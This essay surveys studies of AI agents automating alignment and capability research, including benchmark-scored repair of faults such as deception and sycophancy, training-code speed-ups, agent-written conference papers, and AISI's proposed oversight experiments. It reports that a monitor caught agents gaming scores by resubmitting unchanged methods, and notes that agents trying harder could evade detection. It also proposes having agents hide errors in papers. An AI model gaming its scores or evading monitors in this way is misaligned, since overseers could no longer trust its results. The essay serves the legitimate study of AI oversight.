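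Each fault had three to five benchmarks. If $s_b$ is the trained model's score on benchmark $b$ and $s_{0,b}$ is its score before training, the share of the possible improvement is $c_b$, and the agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares:

$$c_b = \frac{s_b - s_{0,b}}{1-s_{0,b}}, \qquad S = \left(\prod_{b=1}^{m} c_b\right)^{1/m}$$

Raising a score from 60% to 80% closes half the distance to a perfect score. A method that leaves any of the benchmarks unimproved gets an overall score of zero, however well it does on the others. The measure resembles performance gap recovered, except that the ceiling is a perfect score instead of a fully supervised model's result.

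The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their best method for deception closed 82% of the distance. Sycophancy was harder, and the complete system closed 23% and 29% of the distance in two separate runs. For every fault, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the selected methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The repaired models also nearly always did better in Petri audits, in which another AI system invents situations to provoke misbehaviour.

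Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas on seven of the faults from 28 human safety researchers. Each researcher had published on the relevant fault, and they averaged two and a half years in the field.

| | Agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 48 hours for each fault | Up to eight hours for each idea |
| Attempts | About 150 scored methods for each fault | 30 ideas across seven faults |
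| Feedback | A score after every attempt | None |
| Hourly cost | About $4 per agent for use of the model | $150 per person |

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so the experiment does not show that the agents think of better ideas. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method used the same basic approach of training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it.

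The agents also benefited from choosing the best of many noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. The improvements on the unseen benchmarks and in the audits show that the methods worked, but these tests did not include the human ideas.

### The effect on general ability and other limits

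The agents' methods had to pass tests of knowledge (MMLU), arithmetic (GSM8K) and following exact instructions (IFEval). Knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten winning methods. Arithmetic scores held steady or rose for seven, but fell by 10 points for the method meant to fix reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a measure of success). Instruction-following scores fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

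No single fall in instruction following was statistically significant, because the test was too small to detect a fall of less than about 11 to 13 points. But if the repairs had no effect on instruction following, the chance of ten falls out of ten would be 1 in 1,024 for independent results. These results are not fully independent, because several repairs started from the same model, but ten falls would still be unlikely. The repairs therefore probably had an alignment tax in the form of weaker instruction following, which matters for both usefulness and safety.

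In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some but not most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% in Petri audits of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet's data set for that version had only about 2,400 examples. Sonnet chose the data by their effect on these same audits, so the result does not show that its training was nearly as good overall as Anthropic's.

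A monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmissions of an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a winning method. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that agents that tried harder could do more damage.

The most important acknowledged limit is that the study covered only problems where benchmarks or automated audits could measure success. The results may not apply to open-ended research or to undiscovered faults, for which no benchmark exists. When agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so even a known fault needs several good measures. The study also did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and it may have missed losses in abilities other than the three it measured.

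### Speeding up training code

The best results in automated capability research also come from a task with an automatic score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs on every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

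These figures are Anthropic's own. The company warns against reading the factor of 52 as a real-world gain, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code. In a March 2026 survey, 130 research staff gave a median estimate that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

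The company also tested models' research judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, and showed several models the earlier part of each session. Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher had taken in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, models suggested a better step only about 20% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the speed test because another copy of Claude judged the suggestions.

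### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a group led by Princeton researchers (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use, and access to GPUs. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

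Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done nearly all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing broken GPU environments. They had also started with ideas much like those in the original work, but abandoned the most promising ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both agents spent less than half of their budgets for using the model.

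The agents could also ask AI reviewers for comments. Those reviewers found many of the faults that human experts later identified, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers might train agents against such reviewers. The researchers could not tell whether the reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper, because there was no good paper for comparison.

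These papers do not show the hidden errors that the AISI researchers predict. The human reviewers easily saw what was wrong, and Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. But the reviewers had spent months on the same questions and already knew much about the answers. Safety researchers overseeing new AI-written work would often lack that advantage.

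The evaluation covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the result is probably not specific to Claude.

### Is safety the dividing line?

The two papers were not clearly capability research. One was about how far people can understand and control the personas that language models adopt. Two researchers from AISI supplied its research question, and the agent's experiments included a test of whether narrow training leads to broader misbehaviour. The other was about designing a detector for data unlike a model's training data, which concerns reliability more than capability.

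| Research task | Subject | How researchers judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing alignment failures | Safety | Benchmarks and automated audits | Improvement on all ten |
| Speeding up training code | Capability | Speed and correctness checks | About 52 times as fast |
| Controlling model personas | Mostly safety | Expert review | 2 out of 6 |
| Detecting unfamiliar data | Reliability | Expert review | 1 out of 6 |

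The agents' success is more closely related to how easily their work can be checked than to whether it concerns safety or capabilities. Agents built on the same model, Opus 4.8, did well at repairing faults that benchmarks could measure and badly at an open question about personas, though both tasks concern safety. Wen and colleagues' agents, which worked on the weak-to-strong problem, also had an exact score to improve.

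The tasks had different standards of success as well. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study only had to improve a model's behaviour, whereas a conference paper also has to be original. Of the methods they proposed for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on earlier published work. Expert reviewers might have rejected papers about those methods too. The table also has no clear example of capability research that is hard to check, so agents could still be worse at open-ended safety research than at equally open-ended capability research.

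The successes also don't show whether agents are better at safety or capability research, because their scores have no common scale. Closing 82% of the distance to a perfect score leaves at most 18% to gain, while a speed-up has no fixed maximum and its size depends on the starting code. Most of the positive evidence comes from Anthropic testing its own models. Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks, so others can check their work more easily than Anthropic's internal speed test.

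Even if agents were equally good at safety and capability tasks that are equally easy to check, safety research could still fall behind. Suppose agents do a share $c$ of the work $s$ times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their old speed. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organisation, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-c)+c/s}$$

If agents work ten times as fast as people and can take over 90% of capability research, capability research becomes 5.3 times as fast. If they can take over only half of safety research, safety research becomes 1.8 times as fast. The real shares are unknown, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much progress in frontier AI depends on open-ended research. Chen and colleagues also fear that safety will improve more slowly than capability, because some faults may appear only when agents work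 for days, which makes each experiment slow.

### Experiments proposed by AISI

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on hard-to-check research with questions that only experts can judge, or with completed research too recent to be in a model's training data. They propose nine projects.

| Purpose | Proposed project |
|---|---|
| Measure agents' skill | Give an agent the notes and code from a completed project and compare how it continues with what people did |
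| | Test how well agents predict events that are correlated with one another |
| | Have non-experts solve completed research problems with agents, using different team structures and review methods |
| Understand generalisation | Train agents on different easy tasks and see which best prepares them for completed research problems |
| | Study the internal workings of models, or learning theory, to explain how training carries over |
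| Improve oversight | Have an agent condense many papers into a few new studies, and test whether another agent can predict the original conclusions from them |
| | Develop oversight methods that allow for correlated evidence, and test them with non-experts |
| | Compare ways of helping non-experts judge difficult work |
| | Have one team use an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team looks for them |

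None of these compares safety research with capability research as described, but researchers could adapt some of them to do so. They could give the same agent unpublished safety and capability projects, with equal budgets and reviewers of similar expertise, and include in each group some questions that are easy to check and some that are hard. For the project on hidden errors, they could plant similar mistakes in safety and capability papers. If reviewers missed more in the safety papers, that would support the AISI researchers' claim that people find safety research harder to judge.
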